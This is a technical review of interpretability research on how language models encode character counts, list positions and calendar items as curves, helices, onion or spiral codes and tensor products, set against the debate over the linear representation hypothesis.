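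Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Haiku's hidden states, so outside researchers have to test the result in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and fitted a linear probe at every layer of seven models. The table gives the best layer for each model.

| Model | Best layer | R² for the character count | Variance of the averages in three components |
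|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

In the models with high scores, the averages followed a smooth curve, usually a helix in the first three components, so the curve is not unique to Haiku. But the count was harder to read than in Haiku, and the best layer was never among the first two. Three components were enough in these models, while Haiku needed six.

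How well a model predicts line breaks depends on more than its size. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in its family, predicted 19.7% of them correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more, especially how much text with fixed line widths it contains.

The probe's R² is also a poor indicator of how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M but predicted only 36.1% of the line breaks. The Gemma 3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1%, although the one that the researchers probed had an R² of only 0.491. That model's average hidden states lay almost entirely in three dimensions despite the low R², so its individual hidden states must scatter widely around those averages.

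Using a single width brings back a confound that Gurnee and colleagues had avoided. Because every line is about 150 characters wide, the probe may have read the fraction of the line that has passed, or the number of characters remaining, instead of the count. The helix may also reflect progress through the line. For Llama 3.1 8B, a straight-line fit to the angles of the averages in the plane of the first two components gives a period of about 155 characters, close to the width of the text. Testing texts of several widths would show whether the period changes with the width.

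Sinii and Balagansky only measured hidden states, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also intervened on them in the same Llama model. They again found the count most readable at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. Three components held 96.8% of the variance of the averaged hidden states. Two rotated with the count, and the third rose almost steadily. Removing these three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors at every line width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Claim 2 therefore holds for the character count in an open model too.

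Todd and colleagues then asked whether a cleaner curve would make the model better at the task. They trained a small set of added weights to move the averages at layer 5 towards evenly spaced points on an ideal helix, without scoring the model's output. The error is the number of characters between the predicted line break and the correct one.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Average error in characters | Fit of an ideal helix (R²) |
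|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained towards a helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |

The training nearly halved the error, which is strong evidence that the model's behaviour depends on this representation, but much weaker evidence that the helical shape matters. The model with the lowest error had a helix only slightly cleaner than the original model's. When the researchers patched only the helix coordinates of either trained model into the original, the error barely fell, from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside those three dimensions. Shape seemed to matter more in a second task, adding a number of months to a given month. Training the representations of the month and the number towards ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 60.5% for evenly spaced lines.

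### An earlier helix in GPT-2

Researchers had already seen a helix for position in a simpler setting. GPT-2 learns one position vector for each token position from 0 to 1,023. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Yedidia computed the principal components of these vectors and found that the vectors form a helix. In the small version of GPT-2, three dimensions explained about 90% of the variance. He argued that an engineer might instead have reserved one of the 768 coordinates for position and placed all the vectors on a line. Of the nine GPT-2 models he examined, some from OpenAI and some from Stanford, all but GPT-2 XL had a clear helix.

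A helix for token position doesn't give a model a good character count, as GPT-2's low scores show, but token position and character count are represented with a similar geometry. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, and suggested that stable lengths help the model handle normalisation. This bears on the resolution argument because vectors evenly spaced along a long straight line could not all have similar lengths.

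## Why would training produce a curve rather than a straight line?

Curves for position have turned up in character counts, table columns and GPT-2's position vectors, although nobody designed them. A single assumption is enough to derive such curves and largely determines their shape. The assumption is that the similarity between the vectors for two positions depends only on the distance between the positions, so the third and fifth are as similar as the eighth and tenth.

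### From similarities to waves

The similarity of positions i and j, written C(|i − j|), is the inner product of their average hidden states. The similarities of all pairs form a square matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a list of numbers v gives a new list, whose i-th entry is the sum of C(|i − j|)·vⱼ over all j. If the new list is v times a constant, v is an eigenvector of the matrix and the constant is its eigenvalue.

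We can also compute principal components from the eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between positions. After we subtract the overall average from the hidden states, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the positions' coordinates along the first principal component, up to a scaling factor. The next eigenvector gives the coordinates along the second, and so on. Keeping only the first few components gives the best approximation of the similarities in that many dimensions.

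Suppose the positions form a loop, like the hours on a clock, and let v be a wave, vⱼ = cos(θj), that fits around the loop a whole number of times. Position i has one neighbour at distance d on each side. Together they contribute

C(d)·[cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d))] = 2C(d)·cos(θd)·cos(θi).

The factor 2C(d)·cos(θd) is the same for every i, so summing over all distances d gives the original wave times a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same θ has the same eigenvalue, and the coordinates (cos θi, sin θi) place the positions on a circle. If similarity fades steadily with distance, the slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalue, which makes a circle the best layout in two dimensions.

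Suppose, for example, that the vector for each of the four seasons has a similarity (inner product) of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average vector from each lowers every similarity by 0.5, which leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These are the inner products of the corners of a square centred on the origin.

A list has ends, so positions near them lack a partner on one side. Waves still appear if similarity falls by a fixed amount s with each step, so that C(d) = c − s·d. Let u be the result of multiplying the similarity matrix by a list v whose entries sum to zero. To see how u bends at position i, compare uᵢ with its two neighbours. For every j other than i, moving one step away from i changes the distance to j by +1 on one side and −1 on the other, which cancels. Only j = i remains:

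uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁ = −2s·vᵢ.

If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then v itself bends at each position by −2s/λ times its value there. A list that always bends back towards zero, in proportion to its distance from zero, is a wave. The same comparison at the first and last positions shows that the wave must be flat at both ends. If x runs from 0 at the start of a long list to 1 at the end, the eigenvectors are

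cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx), …

with eigenvalues in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first two coordinates trace an arch, and each further coordinate adds a smaller, faster ripple.

If similarity falls steadily, the squared distance between two vectors is also proportional to the number of steps between their positions. The structural probe used the same rule for the number of links between two words in a tree. An exact layout therefore again needs one dimension per step, and the rippled curve is the best approximation in fewer dimensions.

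### Why the probe improves as the curve bends

The coordinate cos(πx) falls all the way from the first position to the last, so a linear probe can use it alone. As on the half circle, this gives an R² of about 0.986, and the second coordinate adds nothing. The third does help, because position is a sum of the odd-numbered waves:

x = 1/2 − (4/π²)·[cos(πx) + cos(3πx)/9 + cos(5πx)/25 + …].

For odd n, wave n accounts for 96/(π⁴n⁴) of the variance of x. Adding the third wave therefore multiplies R² by 82/81.

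| Waves kept | Share of the vectors' variance | R² of a linear probe for x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.986 |
| 1 and 2 | 76% | 0.986 |
| 1 to 3 | 83% | 0.998 |
| 1 to 5 | 89% | 0.999 |

On a scale of 100 positions, the third wave lowers the probe's typical error from 3.5 positions to 1.4 and its error at the two ends from 9.5 to 5.0. So the same cause can produce both a high R² and a strongly curved code. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count takes up six dimensions, although its R² of 0.985 happens to be close to the value for a single wave. Six waves without noise would give an R² of 0.999, so scatter in the individual hidden states probably causes most of Haiku's error.

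A linear probe does much worse on a loop, because the number it has to predict jumps from the highest value back to the lowest. One pair of waves gives an R² of 0.61, and three pairs give 0.83.

### Where the symmetry could come from

The derivation doesn't explain why similarity should depend on distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the text that models learn from. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the separate words, they measure association by

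Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that common embedding methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. So if Mᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between two months or two years, their vectors must consist of waves.

In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, the association between two months, or between two years, fell roughly exponentially with the time between them. An exponential decay produces a loop for months and an open curve for years. The open curve's waves have slightly different frequencies from the cosines above, but approach them as the decay becomes slower.

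In embeddings trained on the same text, the vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 matched the predicted waves in frequency and relative size, though usually not in absolute size. The curve also had kinks at the two world wars, where the assumption fails. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't follow the general pattern.

The evidence from a language model is less precise. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts such as "In the year 1776" and compared its hidden states with the theory only in plots, without measuring the fit numerically. The years again formed a rippled curve. But years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar hidden states, because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token. For US states, the largest component reflected whether a name had one token or two, and the researchers removed it before comparing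 the rest with a map.

They also removed the direct evidence by setting the association between every two months to zero, then trained embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December", for example, and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The geometry therefore depends on how a whole vocabulary varies with the time of year, which makes it robust to gaps in the data.

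### Symmetries other than a shift

Moving every month forward by the same amount is an example of a symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other groups, which are sets of moves that can be combined and undone. If a group can move any word to any other without changing the associations, the coordinates of the word vectors are that group's counterpart of waves. For rotations of a sphere, these are the spherical harmonics, which vary over the surface at increasingly fine scales.

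| Items | Symmetry | Similarities that the symmetry explains (R²) | Cosine between predicted and actual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in 17 million words of Wikipedia | Shifts around the year | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 24 chords in 371 Bach chorales | Transposing and inverting chords | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2 | Rotations of the sky | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The cosines are for the leading components. Shuffling the labels lowered the cosines to 0.35 for months and 0.12 for the sky. In the chorales, the leading components reproduced the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory.

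The third row is weaker support for the theory, because Storan and colleagues used similarities between Mistral's hidden states in place of word statistics. If similarities depend on the angle between two stars, spherical harmonics follow mathematically, wherever the similarities come from. To connect the pattern to text, they looked for it in astronomy books. It appeared in four observing guides with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels. But they had selected these guides from 24 books because the guides' word associations correlated with positions in the sky.

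This extension doesn't cover lists, lines or tables with edges. Shifting every item of a list by one place pushes the last item off the end, so no group of shifts acts on the list. The result for open sequences is therefore still the relevant one for structural position. Karkada and colleagues also calculated the layout of a flat grid with edges, which resembles the rows and columns of a table. The calculated layout reproduced the centre of the grid accurately but distorted the edges.

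### Measuring distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the curve and ask what distances on it mean. They scale every vector to length one and make two assumptions:

- Each value of the quantity has its own vector, which changes continuously with the value.
- For two values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

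For vectors u and v of length one, the second assumption gives

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·(cosine similarity) = 2g(0) − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d².

A short step along the curve therefore has length √(−2g′(0))·d, with the same factor everywhere. Distance along the curve is the sum of these steps, so it is proportional to the difference between the two values. On the half circle, the cosine similarity of two points at an angle d is cos(d) ≈ 1 − d²/2 for small d, so g′(0) = −1/2 and the factor is one. The half circle has length π, which equals the angle between its ends, while the straight line between them has length 2.

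An exponential decay of similarity violates the second assumption because it has a sharp corner at zero distance. For a short step over distance d, the squared length is proportional to d instead of d², so four quarter-steps add up to twice the length of the full step. If all the waves are kept, the curve is infinitely long. Keeping only a few waves smooths the corner, and the theorem then applies on a loop. In an open sequence, the remaining waves are flat at both ends, so the steps there are shorter and distance along the curve is no longer exactly proportional to position.

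Modell and colleagues tested the result on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 and on dates in an OpenAI embedding model. They estimated distance along the curve by stepping between nearby points. The years were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones, which contradicts the theorem if d is the number of years between them. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences between the new values. For the dates, the correlation was 0.97 without any transformation.

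The correlation for years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed. Any curve with its points in the right order will fit perfectly on some scale, so the only evidence is that a scale as simple as the logarithm works.

They also suggest why a model might benefit from the extra dimensions. A weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise or fall with position along a straight line, but on a curve it can also peak. In the layout above, for example, −cos(2πx) is highest in the middle of the list. Since layers begin by applying linear maps to the hidden state, a curved code gives them more functions of position to use. Haiku's boundary heads rely on such a peak.

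### Packing many positions into a few dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues obtained ripples in a simulation that made no assumptions about text. In it, 100 points move on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours in the sequence on either side and repels all the others. The sequence is a loop, which avoids special conditions at the ends. The points settle into a rippled curve because those far apart in the sequence repel each other and six dimensions offer little room. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, the shape that the study found for table rows and columns.

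The researchers also derived ringing from the eigenvector calculation. They started with a loop of vectors, each similar only to its closest neighbours, and kept the five leading dimensions. A few waves can't reproduce such a narrow peak in similarity, so they overshoot on either side. Two waves of equal strength, for example, give a similarity of cos(Δ) + cos(2Δ) at an angle Δ. This is 2 at zero degrees, −1 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees, so similarity falls below zero and then rises again.

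A sharper peak requires more fast waves and so more curvature. Across Haiku's first four layers, the probe vectors for the character count were similar over a progressively narrower range of counts, and the ringing grew stronger. This supports a link between precision and curvature, but the researchers didn't measure any forces during training that correspond to the simulation's attraction and repulsion.

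The simulation also leaves out the kind of linear shift that Haiku's boundary heads use to compare the count with the line width. On a loop made of waves, a single linear map moves every point one position forward by rotating the first pair of coordinates by θ, the second by 2θ and so on. A curve that results only from packing generally has no such map. Haiku's curve is close to the wave layout, since waves captured at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. The fit was this close even though the wave layout spaces counts equally and Haiku's features cover wider ranges at higher counts.

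### Positions that have no word

Wikipedia contains the word "January" many thousands of times, but no word stands for "the third fact in this list", so a model has to compute that position from the context. Extending the co-occurrence theory to structural position would require another reason why the vectors for nearby positions should be similar.

For character counts, a plausible reason is that nearby counts should lead to similar predictions, since almost the same words fit on the line after 41 characters as after 42. This reason is weaker for a list of facts, because if the question is about the fourth fact, naming the third food is just as wrong as naming the first. If all places in the list were equally dissimilar, the eigenvalues would all be equal and the best layout would have no curve. Four places would form a regular tetrahedron, and eight would form its counterpart in seven dimensions.

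Zhou's measurements on lists of eight facts allow a rough comparison of these possibilities. The first two principal components would hold 29% of the variance if all places were equally dissimilar, 79% if similarity fell steadily with distance (the wave layout), and 100% if the places lay on a straight line. Zhou measured 58% in Qwen, 77% in Llama and 84% in Gemma. Llama and Gemma are therefore close to the wave layout, while Qwen is between it and equal dissimilarity.

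However, the addresses of later neighbouring places were much closer together than those of earlier ones. This contradicts the assumption that similarity depends only on distance, which would make all neighbours equally far apart. A logarithmic scale might account for the crowding, as it did for the years in GPT-2. The test would be stronger if researchers chose the scale before measuring the addresses.

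Karkada and colleagues suggest that the theory could apply within a context if models compute co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself. They propose this to explain an earlier experiment, in which other researchers gave language models prompts generated by random walks over a grid of words. The hidden states came to reflect the grid, with distorted edges like those in the calculated layout. A long random walk puts neighbouring words together many times, but a list usually states each fact once, which leaves few co-occurrences to count.

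A direct test would change the statistics of the training data. Researchers could train some small models on lists where confusing neighbouring positions increases the loss at least as much as confusing distant ones, and others on lists where confusing neighbours increases it only slightly. If only the second group developed curves, the similarity of predictions would be a good explanation. If both did, limited space in the model's representations or the requirements of attention heads would be more likely causes. None of these four studies ran such an experiment.

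## Which findings contradict the linear hypothesis, and what do its defenders answer?

Critics of the strong linear representation hypothesis, which is that models represent every feature as a direction, make two objections. First, a quantity such as the character count can lie on a curve, which spans more than one direction. Second, a network could combine position with content by using the position to shrink or rotate the item's vector, instead of adding a position vector to it. A curve can be compatible with linear decodability (claim 1) and a shared additive offset (claim 3), but a code that rescales the items can violate both.

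### Weekdays on a circle

The best-known curves are the circles that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They gave language models 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is". At many layers, the two leading principal components of the hidden states at the starting day or month formed a circle in calendar order. The direction from one day or month to the next changes all the way round the circle, so claim 4 fails. GPT-2 also had the circles, although it was almost unable to do the tasks.

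A model that represents the days of the week as a circle could add two days to Monday by moving two steps around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B works this way and found that it uses ordinary addition instead. To name the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

The evidence comes from patching a learned subspace at layer 18, at the last token of the question. When the researchers patched it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model output 14. It output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of such patches, and it never output a month. The sums 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both lead to September. Patches in the opposite direction made the model convert the sum of an addition problem into a month. Probes found the circle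 of answer months at the last token only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Most of the computation at layer 18 depended on 28 neurons, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

Llama represents the sums in base-10 addition on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, rather than on a straight line. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 is at the same point as 4 and 24. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 coincide on every circle, which may explain the answers that were too high by 100. The result is evidence against the idea that Llama calculates on the calendar circle, but it supports the view that models use features with more than one dimension. To steer the answers through these circles, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the coordinates tenfold, so other parts of the hidden state probably contribute as well.

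### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate points than a continuous ring. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for each day, joined the averages with a smooth closed curve, and moved the hidden state at the day's name along this curve at constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, the model's later hidden states and predictions hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the effect was smoother.

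Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the space between two days on the circle encodes the time of day. Engels and colleagues had raised this possibility by finding that words for early and late times shift a day's hidden state towards its neighbours. In sentences that named a day and one of 22 clock times, the times shifted the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Almost all of the variation due to the clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

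Positions in a list are whole numbers, so a model could represent them as separate points without losing information. Half-steps between those points would then be meaningless, and a steering vector of slightly the wrong length could leave the answer unchanged or skip a position. Dai and colleagues saw both of these outcomes when they moved boxes along their ordering component.

### Two letters in one vector

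Feng and Steinhardt's marks could work by addition because each country had its own hidden state. Addition is not enough when one vector has to hold a whole sequence. Suppose the vector holds two letters, each either A, which contributes 1, or B, which contributes −1. Adding a₁ for the first position and a₂ for the second gives AB and BA the same total, a₁ + a₂. Counting the first letter at full size and the second at half size would instead give 0.5 for AB and −0.5 for BA.

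| Sequence | Letters plus position terms | Second letter at half size |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 + a₁ + a₂ | 1.5 |
| AB | a₁ + a₂ | 0.5 |
| BA | a₁ + a₂ | −0.5 |
| BB | −2 + a₁ + a₂ | −1.5 |

Halving the second letter's contribution gives all four sequences different totals. The sign of the total gives the first letter, so a linear probe can read it. But the second letter alternates between A and B from the top of the last column to the bottom, so a single threshold classifies it correctly for at most three of the four sequences, and a linear probe for it has an R² of only 0.2. To read the second letter reliably, a network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution and use what remains.

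Patching also fails, because both letters are encoded along a single direction, so replacing the value along it replaces both. An additive edit still works perfectly. Changing the second letter from B to A adds 1 to that value whatever the first letter is, and changing the first letter from B to A adds 2 whatever the second letter is.

### Onions in small recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a non-linear code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single hidden state of fixed size. The networks had to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Those with 48 to 1,024 hidden units all learned the task, with accuracies of at least 95%.

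The researchers tested three accounts of the hidden state after the last input token. In the first, each position has its own linear subspace, so exchanging that subspace between two sequences should exchange the token at that position. The second is a variant in which each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. In the third, which they call an onion representation, all positions share the same directions, and each later token is represented at a smaller scale. To test the third account, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the position. The table shows how often the edited network produced the intended sequence.

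| Edit | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the subspace of one position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the subspaces of neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add a rescaled difference | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edit worked. A flaw in the method for finding subspaces is unlikely to explain this, because the method succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs.

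The networks' gates show how the code arises. At each step, a unit keeps a share 1 − z of its old value and takes in a share z of a new one, where z is a gate value between 0 and 1. In the GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In the GRU with 1,024 units, the gates closed sharply at different times, so different groups of units kept different tokens.

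Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, and it is convincing for the small networks. But the code depends on limited capacity, since larger networks used separate subspaces for the same task. Transformers also have less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because their attention heads can read the hidden states of earlier tokens.

### A direction that turns with position

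Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied English words instead of random tokens, which are an unusual kind of sequence. They analysed an LSTM, a recurrent network related to the GRU, that repeats words given as phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. It had 128 hidden units and was trained on the 30,000 most frequent English words.

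The researchers isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after it. The contributions became shorter at later positions, as the onion account predicts. But a phoneme's contributions at two positions also became less similar in direction as the positions moved apart, until they were nearly orthogonal. If position changed only the length, they would point in the same direction.

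The researchers therefore compared two ways of editing a phoneme p places into a word. Both add

φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old),

where x_old and x_new are vectors for the two phonemes and ⊙ multiplies them unit by unit with the scaling factors in φ(p). In the onion version, φ(p) = gγᵖ + βp + b, an exponential decay plus a linear drift, with separate values of g, γ, β and b for each unit. In the spiral version, the drift is gone, the scale can only decay, and the direction also turns by a fixed angle with each position. The state has 256 values, which the researchers grouped into 128 pairs, each with its own speed of rotation. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then produced exactly the intended sequence of phonemes.

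| Edit | Real word into invented word | Invented word into real word |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the subspace of one position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Exchange the subspace of two neighbouring positions | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The spiral's advantage came mainly from the fourth position onward, where decay alone barely separates neighbouring positions. Adding rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion version lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. Momeni and colleagues take this as evidence that rotation helps only when combined with steady decay. Yet rotation at zero speed changes nothing, so the onion version with rotation includes the one without it as a special case. The drop must therefore come from how the training went or from overfitting, and so might part of the decaying version's gain. The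 declining similarity between positions is independent evidence for rotation, although neighbouring phonemes could also contribute to it.

These results all come from one trained network. The researchers also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to sentences. The response changed less from one phoneme to the next as a word went on (rank correlation −0.38), for both predictable and unpredictable phonemes. The recordings contained too few repetitions to test for rotation.

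### One formula for all these codes

Paul Smolensky proposed a general scheme in 1990 that covers all of these codes. A tensor product representation describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as the letters of a sequence, in roles, such as first and second place. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these tables, which a linear map may then turn into a single vector:

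h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

With A = 1 and B = −1, each tensor product in the two-letter example is the role vector or its negative, so the codes differ only in their role vectors.

| Code | First role | Second role | AB | Letters that a linear map can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| Separate directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | Both |
| Onion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The first |
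| Spiral with a turn of 30 degrees | (1, 0) | (0.43, 0.25) | (0.57, −0.25) | Both |

A linear map can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the onion code, the second role is half the first, so the roles are not independent. Even a small turn makes them independent, but recovering the fillers can then amplify noise. In the last row, a linear map has to multiply the second coordinate by four to recover the second letter, which also multiplies any noise in that coordinate by four. As the turn approaches 90 degrees, the spiral becomes a code with separate directions. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the turn grows towards 90 degrees in larger networks, which would agree with the change that Csordás and colleagues saw as network size increased.

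In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for tensor products in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. The models read lists of three to five nouns, with each list ending in a full stop. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the list from the hidden state at the full stop, and it typically got more than 85% of the lists exactly right. They then fitted tensor products to these hidden states and gave the network the approximations instead.

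The approximations worked about as well as the real hidden states when each role combined a word's position from the beginning with its position from the end, which gives only twelve roles for such lists. Using the preceding word as the role did much worse, despite 301 possible roles, so the fit did not depend simply on the number of adjustable vectors. This doesn't mean the models count from both ends, since a scheme with both counts can imitate one that counts only from the beginning. In small networks trained on letters, the better single count was usually from the left for copying a sequence and from the right for reversing it.

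The reconstruction network was not part of the language model, so the list experiment can't show that the model uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced hidden states inside GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with tensor products while it processed arithmetic, logic, code and sentences. They report that the tensor products approximated the hidden states well. They also edited representations so that "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" had the effect of "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

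In a tensor product, moving a word from the second place to the third changes the hidden state by f ⊗ (r₃ − r₂), where f is the word's vector and r₂ and r₃ are the vectors for the two places. This change depends on the word, so claim 3's additive offset, which is the same for every word, fails for a vector that holds a whole list. Zhou's results are compatible with this because the hidden state at the end of a question has to indicate only one place at a time, and adding an address is enough for that.

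### What the replies answer

The simplest reply is that some features are still directions, so the weak form of the hypothesis survives. But this form is too easy to defend because, as Lee and colleagues point out, anyone who meets a counterexample can say afterwards that the feature was not one of the "some". Supporting cases don't help much either, because evidence about one feature doesn't carry over to another, and new models have new hidden states to test.

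Another reply is that a feature can have several dimensions. Csordás and colleagues recall that the hypothesis originally combined two ideas, that features are directions and that each has one dimension. They add that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah considered the first more important. On this view, the weekday is a feature with two dimensions. A hidden state would then be a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface, and a single direction would be the special case in which the curve is a straight ray.

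Defenders can also say that a curve inside a linear subspace is still linearly accessible. In one respect it is more accessible than a line, because a straight cut can separate any weekday on a circle from the other six, while a threshold on a line can separate only the first or last value from the rest. The margin shrinks quickly as points are added. With seven evenly spaced points, each point's nearest neighbours lie behind it by 38% of the radius, but with 150 points they lie behind it by less than 0.1%. Long counts therefore need more dimensions to stay readable in this way.

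These last two replies deal with curves. The onion code is a harder case because it has no separate subspace for the second letter, and no linear probe can read that letter reliably. Defenders could still call the code linear by redefining the features. If "A in first place" and "A in second place" are separate features, with the vectors 1 and 0.5, every hidden state in the example is a sum of feature vectors. The code then meets Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation, but it still lacks linear accessibility.

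Treating every combination of word and role as its own feature would require 3,600 unrelated vectors for the noun lists, which have 300 words and twelve roles. A tensor product needs only 300 vectors for the words and twelve for the roles. If the vectors were unrelated, researchers also couldn't predict how a model represents a word in a role where they had never seen it. But when McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, the fit extended to sentences in which it was. The features therefore seem to combine systematically, which a list of directions doesn't explain.

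### Can the hypothesis still be wrong?

These replies can make the hypothesis impossible to refute. The averages for seven weekdays always fit into six dimensions, so a defender who allows six can't be proved wrong, whereas a claim that two are enough could have failed. Defenders who choose the probe's target after seeing the shape will also always find a linear code. For example, a linear probe can fit the weekday ring perfectly if the target is the pair of coordinates on a circle, but not if it is a number from 1 to 7.

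Lee and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this. Besides the model, layer and inputs, the researcher must specify the target values, a measure of error and the largest acceptable error. The feature is linearly represented if some linear map has an average error within that limit.

The linear hypothesis can be tested, and sometimes fails, when it is stated for a specific case. For example, the claim that a GRU keeps the token at each position in a separate linear subspace is false for the networks with 48 units and true for those with 1,024. But each result covers only its own case, so the general claim that models represent features linearly is only a summary of many such tests.

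### Why unrestricted maps prove too little

Csordás and colleagues note that causal analysis can, in principle, use non-linear maps to find variables that are coded non-linearly. Researchers can translate a hidden state into variables with any reversible function, exchange a variable between two inputs, and translate the result back. But Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that with arbitrary non-linear maps, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

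A small case shows why. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number, the place of the requested fact (1, 2, 3 or 4), and its later layers name the food at that place. Someone claims that the model really stores two yes-or-no variables, one for the half of the list and one for the place within that half. The map

1 → (0, 0), 2 → (0, 1), 3 → (1, 0), 4 → (1, 1)

supports this claim perfectly. Taking the first variable from a question about the third fact and the second from a question about the second fact gives (1, 1), which translates back to place 4, and the model names the fourth food as predicted.

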